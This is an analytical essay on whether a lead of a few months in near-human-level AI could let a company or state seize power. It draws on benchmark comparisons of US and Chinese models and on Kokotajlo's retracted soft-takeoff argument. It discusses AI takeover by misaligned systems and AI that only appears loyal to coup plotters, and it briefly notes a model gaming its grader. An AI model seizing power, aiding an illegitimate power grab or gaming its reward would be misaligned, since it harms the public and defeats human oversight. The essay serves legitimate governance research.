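# Is a lead in near-human-level AI decisive when rivals hold similar systems?

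## What counts as a decisive lead, near-human-level AI and a similarly equipped rival

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance and safety disagree about how much power a small technical lead could bring. In the disputed case, one company's AI is a few months ahead of everyone else's. Its chief executive, perhaps with allies in government, uses it to plan a seizure of the state, break into military networks and flood the public with propaganda. The courts, the army, rival companies and foreign governments have AI that is nearly as good. Some researchers think a few months' lead could be enough to seize the state. Others expect those resisting to offset the lead with their comparable tools.

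An attempt like this is a human-led power grab, in which people use AI to take power illegitimately. In an AI takeover, by contrast, the systems act on their own goals. A check is any institution or actor able to stop a power grab, such as a court, an army, a rival firm or another state. Terms such as "decisive" and "human-level" need more care, because writers on both sides use them loosely.

### Decisive strategic advantage

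The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a superiority, in technology and otherwise, great enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis). The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls the power to destroy a "major strategic advantage" and sets the threshold at catastrophes that kill at least ten million people. An actor could have this power without being able to govern any territory.

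Bostrom's wording is hard to check against observable facts. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical test, under which an actor has the advantage if it could, on its own and with plausible political will, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. An actor that can permanently halt its rivals' progress will eventually dominate them, and it may not need a war, since a treaty with harsh enforcement could have the same effect. The advantage also depends on what others have. The EA Forum's entry notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

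Seizing one state takes far less than gaining control over the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought's report on how a small group could take over a country, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter needs superiority in only a few places for a few days, against opponents who may hesitate, and needs no advantage over foreign armies. But Forethought thinks that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, currently the United States, could ultimately give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world.

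A state can also stay much stronger than its rivals for decades and never control them. Mateusz describes a country that could win a war against a rival bloc but would suffer sizable losses, or that could bargain from a privileged position but not dictate terms. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures by a side that was stronger on every measure. Iraq fits less well, since the United States did remove the government, as it set out to do. The United States also limited what it would do to win all three wars, so they are weaker evidence about an actor that would set no such limits.

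An advantage can be decisive for one actor and useless to another because they differ in how much harm they will accept. Pimpale gives the example of a biological weapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might use but a democratic government would not. Bostrom separates having an advantage from being willing to use it, while Pimpale makes willingness part of the definition.

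The standard example is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, attributes the country's restraint to "quintessentially human considerations". It is less clear whether the bomb gave a decisive advantage. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world by nuclear attack, but that any small group inside the country would have struggled to do the same. Another participant doubted that even the country could have done it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace's point about small groups also applies to AI, since a faction can use its country's advantage only if it can get the people who operate the weapons to cooperate,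 or can do without them.

### Near-human-level and superhuman AI

Near-human-level AI roughly matches skilled professionals at most cognitive work but is not far beyond the best of them. Superhuman AI clearly surpasses the best human experts in the domains that matter for gaining power. Forethought uses a similar threshold and includes weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence among those domains. An AI does not need to excel at everything to cross this threshold. Sotala describes "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation, any one of which might be enough in an AI that is unremarkable elsewhere. How much skill is dangerous also depends on how well prepared the defenders are, because the same ability to design pathogens is a greater threat to a badly prepared world.

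The border between the two levels is blurred because AI labour does not come in the same amounts as human labour. It therefore helps to separate quality, which is how hard a problem a single system can solve, from quantity, which is how much work all the running copies do in a given time. A country has a limited number of first-rate hackers, who take years to train and need sleep. A developer with one AI system of the same quality can run as many copies as its chips allow, without breaks.

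Estimates of how large an AI workforce could be vary widely. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI project could run one to ten billion copies, if each needed no more computation than a human brain, and that their longer hours would make them equal to five to fifty billion workers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at more than ten times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking fifty times as fast as a person. For existing systems, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate tens of millions in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a post for the research institute Epoch AI. Their estimate covers only the narrow set of tasks that AI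 could already do, and they call the calculation speculative.

Ten thousand copies of an AI as skilled as an expert hacker, each working fifty times as fast as a person, could inspect as much code in a week as half a million people working around the clock. No human organisation could match that, even if no single copy were more skilled than the best human. Running many copies helps most when the work divides into independent pieces, as the search for software flaws does. It helps much less when progress depends on a physical experiment, a factory or an idea that none of the copies has. Developers can also run fewer copies and give each one more computation, which often produces better answers. A company with plenty of expert-level AI labour may therefore already have a small amount of superhuman labour.

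The models of late 2026 fall on both sides of the border. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), more cautiously describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list, as formally verified progress. The researchers' own experiment at Google DeepMind gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly at a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

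Ordinary professional work lies between these extremes. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes a test by Google DeepMind and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Its 200 tasks are modelled on the work of architects, doctors, lawyers and others, and each would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, met a weighted average of 56.6% of the harder requirements. The next two models scored 54.3% and 53%, and the researchers considered the scores too close for the differences to be conclusive. These results suggest that the best models still fall somewhat short of skilled professionals in long, document-heavy work, although they outdo the best mathematicians on some problems.

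For a power grab, an AI's strongest abilities may matter more than its average ability. *AI #197*, a digest by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz from early December 2026, reports that American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances, and that eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid change of encryption methods. The facts were still unclear when he wrote, but he took the episode as a warning that AI will break things in ways nobody had listed beforehand.

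### What a rival needs in order to match the leader

Rivals have parity with the leader when they can use AI about as capable as the leader's and run it at a comparable scale. To act as a check on the leader, a rival needs similar capability, similar computing power, permission to use the system, and readiness to act with it. It may have some of these but not others.

A rival is similarly equipped only if its AI has matching capability in the domains that decide the contest. The best models of late 2026 score similarly on general tests, but two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in cyber offence or military planning.

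Computing power determines how many copies of a model an organisation can run, so two organisations with the same model have different workforces if one owns ten times as many chips. Efficiency matters too. According to Google, as reported by Spider's Web, its Gemini 4 Carbon came within about two points of Claude Fable 5.2 on the professional tasks at less than a sixth of the cost per task, so it could do more than six times as many tasks for the same money. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal a finished model from an American laboratory. China would still need chips and electricity to run many copies, and Aschenbrenner thought it could supply both.

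Access to AI also depends on permission, because developers do not sell everything they have. The access gap is the difference between the AI that a developer can use internally and the AI that others may use. Forethought notes that companies run new models internally for months before release, that employees have had versions with few safety restrictions, and that the strongest abilities in hacking and military research will probably never reach the public in full. The gap has little effect on rival developers, which have internal models of their own. It matters more for institutions that act as checks on power but are only customers of AI developers, such as courts, legislatures and newspapers. A parliamentary committee that wants to know whether someone has tampered with the army's software may find that its model refuses to help, while the plotters use a version without such limits.

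Readiness to act is the hardest condition to measure. Someone has to notice the attempt, decide to resist it and have the means to do so. Forethought warns that company leaders could conceal how good their internal systems are. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work when others know about them, such as a nuclear deterrent, from those that work only in secret, such as a drone swarm that an AI company builds without the state's knowledge. Having equally good AI helps little against a secret swarm if nobody is looking for it. An army may have an excellent model but not yet have connected it to its sensors and command posts. A rival company may see what is happening but have neither soldiers nor legal authority, or it may prefer to make a deal with the likely winner.

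Forethought sees a serious risk of a coup even when several AI companies have similar capabilities, though a smaller one than if a single project dominates. The institutions that have to stop a coup may still be less capable than the plotters.

### The two positions

People who think a modest lead can win usually expect it to grow. Aschenbrenner argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems speed up AI progress, a lead of months could be the difference between having roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its central belief is that whoever builds superhuman AI will be able to control it. Its adherents commonly add that once AI does the research, any gap between developers can only widen. A second argument is that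 in some contests the slightly stronger side wins nearly every time, so a small lead is enough, even if it never grows, as long as the leader can choose such a contest.

Their opponents hold that rivals with comparable AI can find the same software flaws, anticipate the same plans and build the same weapons, so a modest lead would not be decisive. In the discussion that Grace led, the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities changed very fast. Pimpale adds that if systems take months or years to become strongly superhuman, several projects may advance together and none may gain a massive lead. On this view, a lead is decisive only if the leader reaches superhuman AI while its rivals are still near human level. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on superhuman AI, so he and the sceptics disagree mainly about how long rivals would stay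 behind once the leader had it.

If only superhuman AI gives a decisive lead, people attempting a power grab must be able to control it. This is the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developer, or the person it acts for, intends. Developers shape a model partly by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing what the developer meant. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes this fault in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Extreme power concentration* describes the opposite danger, that AI which reliably obeys its operators gives them immense power. If the AI systems only appear loyal, Forethought thinks a coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems seized power themselves.

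## How far ahead the leading AI developers are

The dispute depends partly on how large developers' leads are. In late 2026 the leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart, and the best Chinese companies trail them by roughly six to nine months. These figures are approximate because different ways of measuring a lead often give different answers.

### Ways to measure a lead

The most common way to measure a lead is to compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right, so researchers merge many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI combines more than 50 in its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A model that scores 165 is not 10% better than GPT-5 in any practical sense. The index is more useful for tracking how fast models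 improve. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time. The commentator scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this length of time doubles about every four months in software engineering. Scaling01 thinks other fields are probably on a similar path, but researchers have measured the trend most thoroughly in software.

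The clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Researchers can't observe this in advance, so they measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. This lag equals the clock-time lead only if the follower improves as quickly from now on as the leader did.

A developer can have much more computing power than a rival and still have only a slightly better model.

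The measured gap between developers depends on the choice of test, even for a single model. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Each looked for the earlier American model that GLM-5.2 matched, and Epoch AI's scores allow the same comparison.

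| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

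The difficulty of the tests explains part of this spread. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a public set of school competition problems in mathematics. Both scores are too close to full marks to reveal the gap between the models. On a private benchmark in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. Public test questions can also end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. Z.ai itself had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it at most two months behind, but CAISI's private benchmark put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

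A lead can also look different in months than in points on the same index. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, by an average of four months or 8 points since January 2026. But at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take about seven months. The two measures differ because progress comes in jumps. The lag in months is measured back to the first closed model that matched the follower, while the gap in points is measured to the best closed model of the day. If the leader has just released a much better model, the follower may match a model from a few months ago and still be far below the newest one. After such a jump, the lag in months understates how long the follower will need to catch up.

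### The leading American companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that these models led for a median of about seven weeks. It counts a model as the new leader even if its score is higher by less than the margin of error, so several of these leads would be longer if it required a clear difference.

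A company can also stay ahead for longer than seven weeks by overtaking its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and o1 then led for another 98. This kept OpenAI ahead for more than six months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were close together again in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the previous best model, Astra, at 169. They estimate a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Opus 5.5, so a small difference in points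 may mean very little.

Five points are about four months of progress at the recent rate, so by this measure Anthropic was about four months ahead of OpenAI in mid-November. OpenAI may catch up sooner, because it was already working on its next models when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. If the typical seven weeks still hold, a lead of this size will often disappear with a rival's next release.

### Chinese and open-weight models

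Most of the leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so the gap between China and the United States overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. In the estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag may have grown, but the last figure comes from a narrower set of tests.

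AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability has narrowed. Those from January to September 2025 trailed the leading models by six to ten months, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by four to seven. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ran it through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the long attack, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. GLM-5.2's results are comparable to those of models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

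Most estimates of the overall gap between the US and China fall between six and nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's average of about seven months, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Leaderboards have changed much faster than these averages. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI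 warned that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

In early October analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind this figure as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a benchmark called LiveBench. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered the Chinese scores, but too slightly to explain an 18-point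 gap. American companies also released better models in those weeks. The 3% figure is probably the more misleading estimate, because a difference of a few points between high scores on one benchmark can represent many months of work.

### Computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in model quality. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the top Chinese ones, counting the power Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole, which seems too high for them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, or roughly seven to one.

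The Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months in capability. Chinese models are closer than that, partly because their developers learn from American ones. Matching the leader's current computing power would take longer. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the new capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's capacity would need four doublings, or about three years, to reach that level.

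Cheaper models offset some of this disadvantage. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. Advertised prices also include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how much work each side could do with the same hardware.

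### What a few months are worth

If we know the rate of progress, we can convert a lead in months into a lead in capability. At 14 to 15 index points a year, a four-month lead is about 5 points, the same as the difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's AI can also handle tasks twice as long, so it might manage a two-week software project as reliably as the follower's manages a one-week project.

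In general, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long as the follower can, where *t* is the lead in months and *d* is the doubling time in months. If progress ran three times as fast, three doublings would fit into the same four months and the factor would be eight. The last column of the table assumes that progress speeds up like this while the follower stays the same number of months behind.

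| Clock-time lead | Index points at the present rate | Ratio of task lengths at the present rate | Ratio if progress ran three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 8 | 3.4 | 38 |
| 9 months | 11 | 4.8 | 108 |

Epoch AI found that its index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. The best scores among non-reasoning models have risen by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point lead would represent ten months of progress instead of four.

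A ratio of task lengths does not measure power directly, because the follower can sometimes divide a long project into shorter pieces and have people check the results. The follower can also already do some dangerous tasks. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. Working without human help in an offline test environment, the model built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed with Google's Chrome. A rival six or seven months behind on hacking can therefore still threaten software with more than 200 million users.

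### Unreleased models and actual use

These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models, so they miss the access gap, which is probably wider at American companies because Chinese ones tend to release their best models quickly. ChinaTalk's author therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months, but this is a personal estimate that outsiders cannot easily check. Comparisons between American companies have the same problem, because one could have a much better internal model even when their public scores are nearly equal.

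Test scores are also a poor guide to what an organisation can do with a model. AISI's simulated networks have no staff or software trying to stop the intruder, so a model that gets through them might fail against a well-defended target. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation.

None of these indices measures how quickly an army or ministry adopts new models, and slow adoption could cancel a lead. Suppose one country's companies are seven months ahead, but its army takes 18 months to put a new model into service, while the rival's army takes nine. The first army would be using 18-month-old models. The rival's army would be using nine-month-old models that were seven months behind when they came out, so they would match the leader's models from 16 months ago. The army of the country with the weaker AI companies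 would be two months ahead.

### The size of a modest lead today

The lead among the top American companies is usually modest, from a few weeks to four months, or up to about 5 index points. American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, which at the present rate of progress means their systems can complete tasks about three to five times as long. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer.

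At the present rate of progress, a Chinese developer with a lag of this size has roughly the AI that the American leaders had earlier in the same year. Its shortage of chips may be a greater handicap than the lag. Even with a model equal to the best American one, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

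## Whether faster progress makes a short lead enough

The leads of 2026 look small when measured in months, but they could still matter a great deal if AI speeds up technology in general, because a leader could then fit decades of ordinary progress into a few months. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose team later wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued that a lead of between four months and three years could be enough to take over the world. He withdrew the argument in January 2021 because he found a mistake in it.

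### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to spread as industrial technology did, with continuous growth, many projects sharing in it through trade and copying, and none getting far ahead. Researchers call this a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, an AI becomes vastly superhuman within a short time. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He then argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

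Since industrialisation, he claimed, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead needed should shrink in proportion, to three years. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough. He thought that technology projects often have leads of this size, and that the leading AI project could keep one for the few years the transition would last. He put the chance of a single project gaining the ability to take over at 30% or more. He did not expect a human group to use that ability, but he worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would.

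The leader could use everything that others published and keep its own discoveries secret, so it would always know more than any single rival without having to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, since these depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from one company. He also thought that investors or a government would support a company that sold little, just as Google's parent company was then covering DeepMind's losses.

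Kokotajlo gave the example of a project whose lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own factors of 10 and 100 give only 5 to 50 years. A lead equal to 5 years would be far short of the 30 years the leader needs.

The leads of 2026 are near the bottom of his range. A four-month lead would equal a 30-year lead in the industrial era only if progress were 90 times as fast as it was then. For the American lead over China, which is six to nine months, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times as fast.

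### Whether 30 years was ever enough

Kokotajlo compared countries using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, and that several other countries in the past 300 years had a similar advantage over the world of 30 years earlier.

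His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He believed that a single ship of a new type could often defeat all the older ones together, and that in air combat, planes 30 years newer than their opponents would be limited only by ammunition. Small, advanced countries also conquered much larger ones in the colonial era. In his view, any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

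One reader of the post objected that the Germany of 1939 could not have fought for long in 1910, because it had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering western Europe. The reader added that Germany received supplies from the Soviet Union until 1941 that tsarist Russia could not have provided, and that the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or would have reorganised within a year or two and conquered the world then. He later said that the reader might be right, and called himself an armchair general.

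The same reader gave Afghanistan, one of the failed American wars that Mateusz cites, as a real example of such a gap, because most of the serious weapons there dated from the war that ended in 1989.

The supply objection is serious for AI, because a company whose software is years ahead still depends on chips, electricity and factories that other people control. Kokotajlo's claim is also hard to test against history, because no great power was ever 30 years ahead of all the others. His colonial example supports both sides, since the great powers easily beat countries that lacked their technology but stopped one another.

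### The mistake

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo restated his argument that a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and explained his mistake. He had confused the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks with the leader's lead in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many such ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

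He explained this with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas. A project can publish an idea, which makes it available to all, or hoard it, so rivals have to discover it themselves. Each project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use.

Suppose first that no project shares anything. The leader knows more, so it discovers more, and its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first.

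Suppose the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between them still grows a little, but the second car now covers that distance in much less time.

An example shows why this undermines the argument. If each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300, the follower needs three years to catch up. The leader needs a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas, so it has a tenth of what it needs. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the lead needed falls from 30 years to three, as Kokotajlo said. But the 300 ideas are now worth only 0.3 years, so the leader still has a tenth of what it needs. The original argument compared the new three-year requirement with the old three-year lead. To remain three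 years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 3,000 ideas, which Kokotajlo considered almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The leader's own research can improve on this. Kokotajlo gave no figures, but his assumptions allow a rough calculation. Let *s* be the share of its new ideas that the leader discovers and hoards, and suppose the follower does its own secret research in proportion to what it knows. If progress becomes *k* times as fast, the leader's lead in ideas grows by a factor of *k*^*s*. The table starts from the same 300 ideas and a requirement of 3,000.

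| Share of new ideas the leader discovers and hoards | Clock-time lead after a tenfold speed-up | Lead as a share of what it needs, tenfold speed-up | The same, hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 11 months | 32% | 100% |
| All | 3 years | 100% | 1,000% |

With Kokotajlo's figure of 10%, a hundredfold speed-up raises the leader's advantage from a tenth of the necessary lead to about a sixth. His original conclusion holds if the leader shares nothing and uses no public research, or if it produces about half of the ideas it uses and progress speeds up a hundredfold.

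Faster progress shortens the lead in calendar time, but in this calculation it shortens the lead needed for dominance just as quickly, so the leader is no worse off. This assumes that a fixed number of ideas is always enough for dominance. When a reader suggested measuring the necessary lead in ideas, Kokotajlo agreed that this might be better. He said it would be a striking confirmation if data showed that the years needed for dominance had fallen as fast as the output of ideas had risen. Nobody in the discussion had such data.

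### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo withdrew only the claim that the leader would probably keep its lead. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff and that leads of this size were common. He also listed forces that could lengthen a lead. The front-runner attracts talent and investment, gets more data as more people use its products, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. After finding his mistake, he thought these forces would have to be very strong for the leader to keep its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which Sytsma wrote for the research organisation RAND, models how a temporary lead of this kind can become economic dominance.

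Kokotajlo made an exception for research concentrated in one place. If a single company did 30% of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. The example above gives this some support. At 10,000 ideas a year, the company would discover 3,000, so it could hoard the entire requirement within a year if its rivals had only public ideas and rediscovered none of its secrets. But its share matters less than how far it exceeds the next company's. If its nearest rival did 20% of the research and also kept it secret, the gap would grow by only 1,000 ideas a year, and the company would need nearly three years, or decades if overall research were ten times slower.

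In the discussion of the retraction, another reader suggested that spying and leaks might speed up less than research does, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, but he was unsure whether the effect was strong enough to offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

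Automated research could create the concentration his exception requires. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a future in which AI does all AI research by the end of 2027. According to the paper, the resulting intelligence explosion would probably come mostly from better software and raise capabilities quickly, increasing the risk that one laboratory or government gains a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would then rely much less on public research, because most of its new ideas would come from its own AI systems.

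By July 2026 Kokotajlo was recommending policies to prevent this. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he warns that the balance of power could swing wildly towards whichever nation gets superintelligence first. He wants the United States and China to ban rapid intelligence explosions and require AI companies to publish their research, so that other companies and countries can catch up. In terms of his toy model, the plan would increase the share of ideas that are public and so shorten the leader's clock-time lead.

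### Companies and great powers

Christiano accepted part of the argument. He thought it would not be crazy for a major world power to get ahead in technology and eventually "be able to win a war handily", and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. He did not think the same of a company, which starts out much smaller than the rest of the world.

In the discussion that Grace led in 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. Another participant replied that a project could aim for a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal wealth faster than the world economy created it. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that others were more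 likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than to let it steal theirs. He allowed for one exception, in which AI research suddenly and unexpectedly became the most valuable activity in the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then end up with 90%.

The leading companies of 2026 have outgrown the billion-dollar team. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years if its recent growth continued, which he does not expect. That would equal the output of Christiano's team after its 10,000-fold improvement. A company that large would have sold its products to much of the world, and governments would find it hard to overlook.

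Christiano also disputed that a company could afford to keep its technology to itself. Without sales it would have less money for computing power, and in a fast-growing economy its competitors would quickly outspend it. If its technology were good enough to beat everyone, it could take over just by selling products. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. Others noted that a company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies already do this, so it is easier to earn money while keeping technology secret than Christiano's objection suggests.

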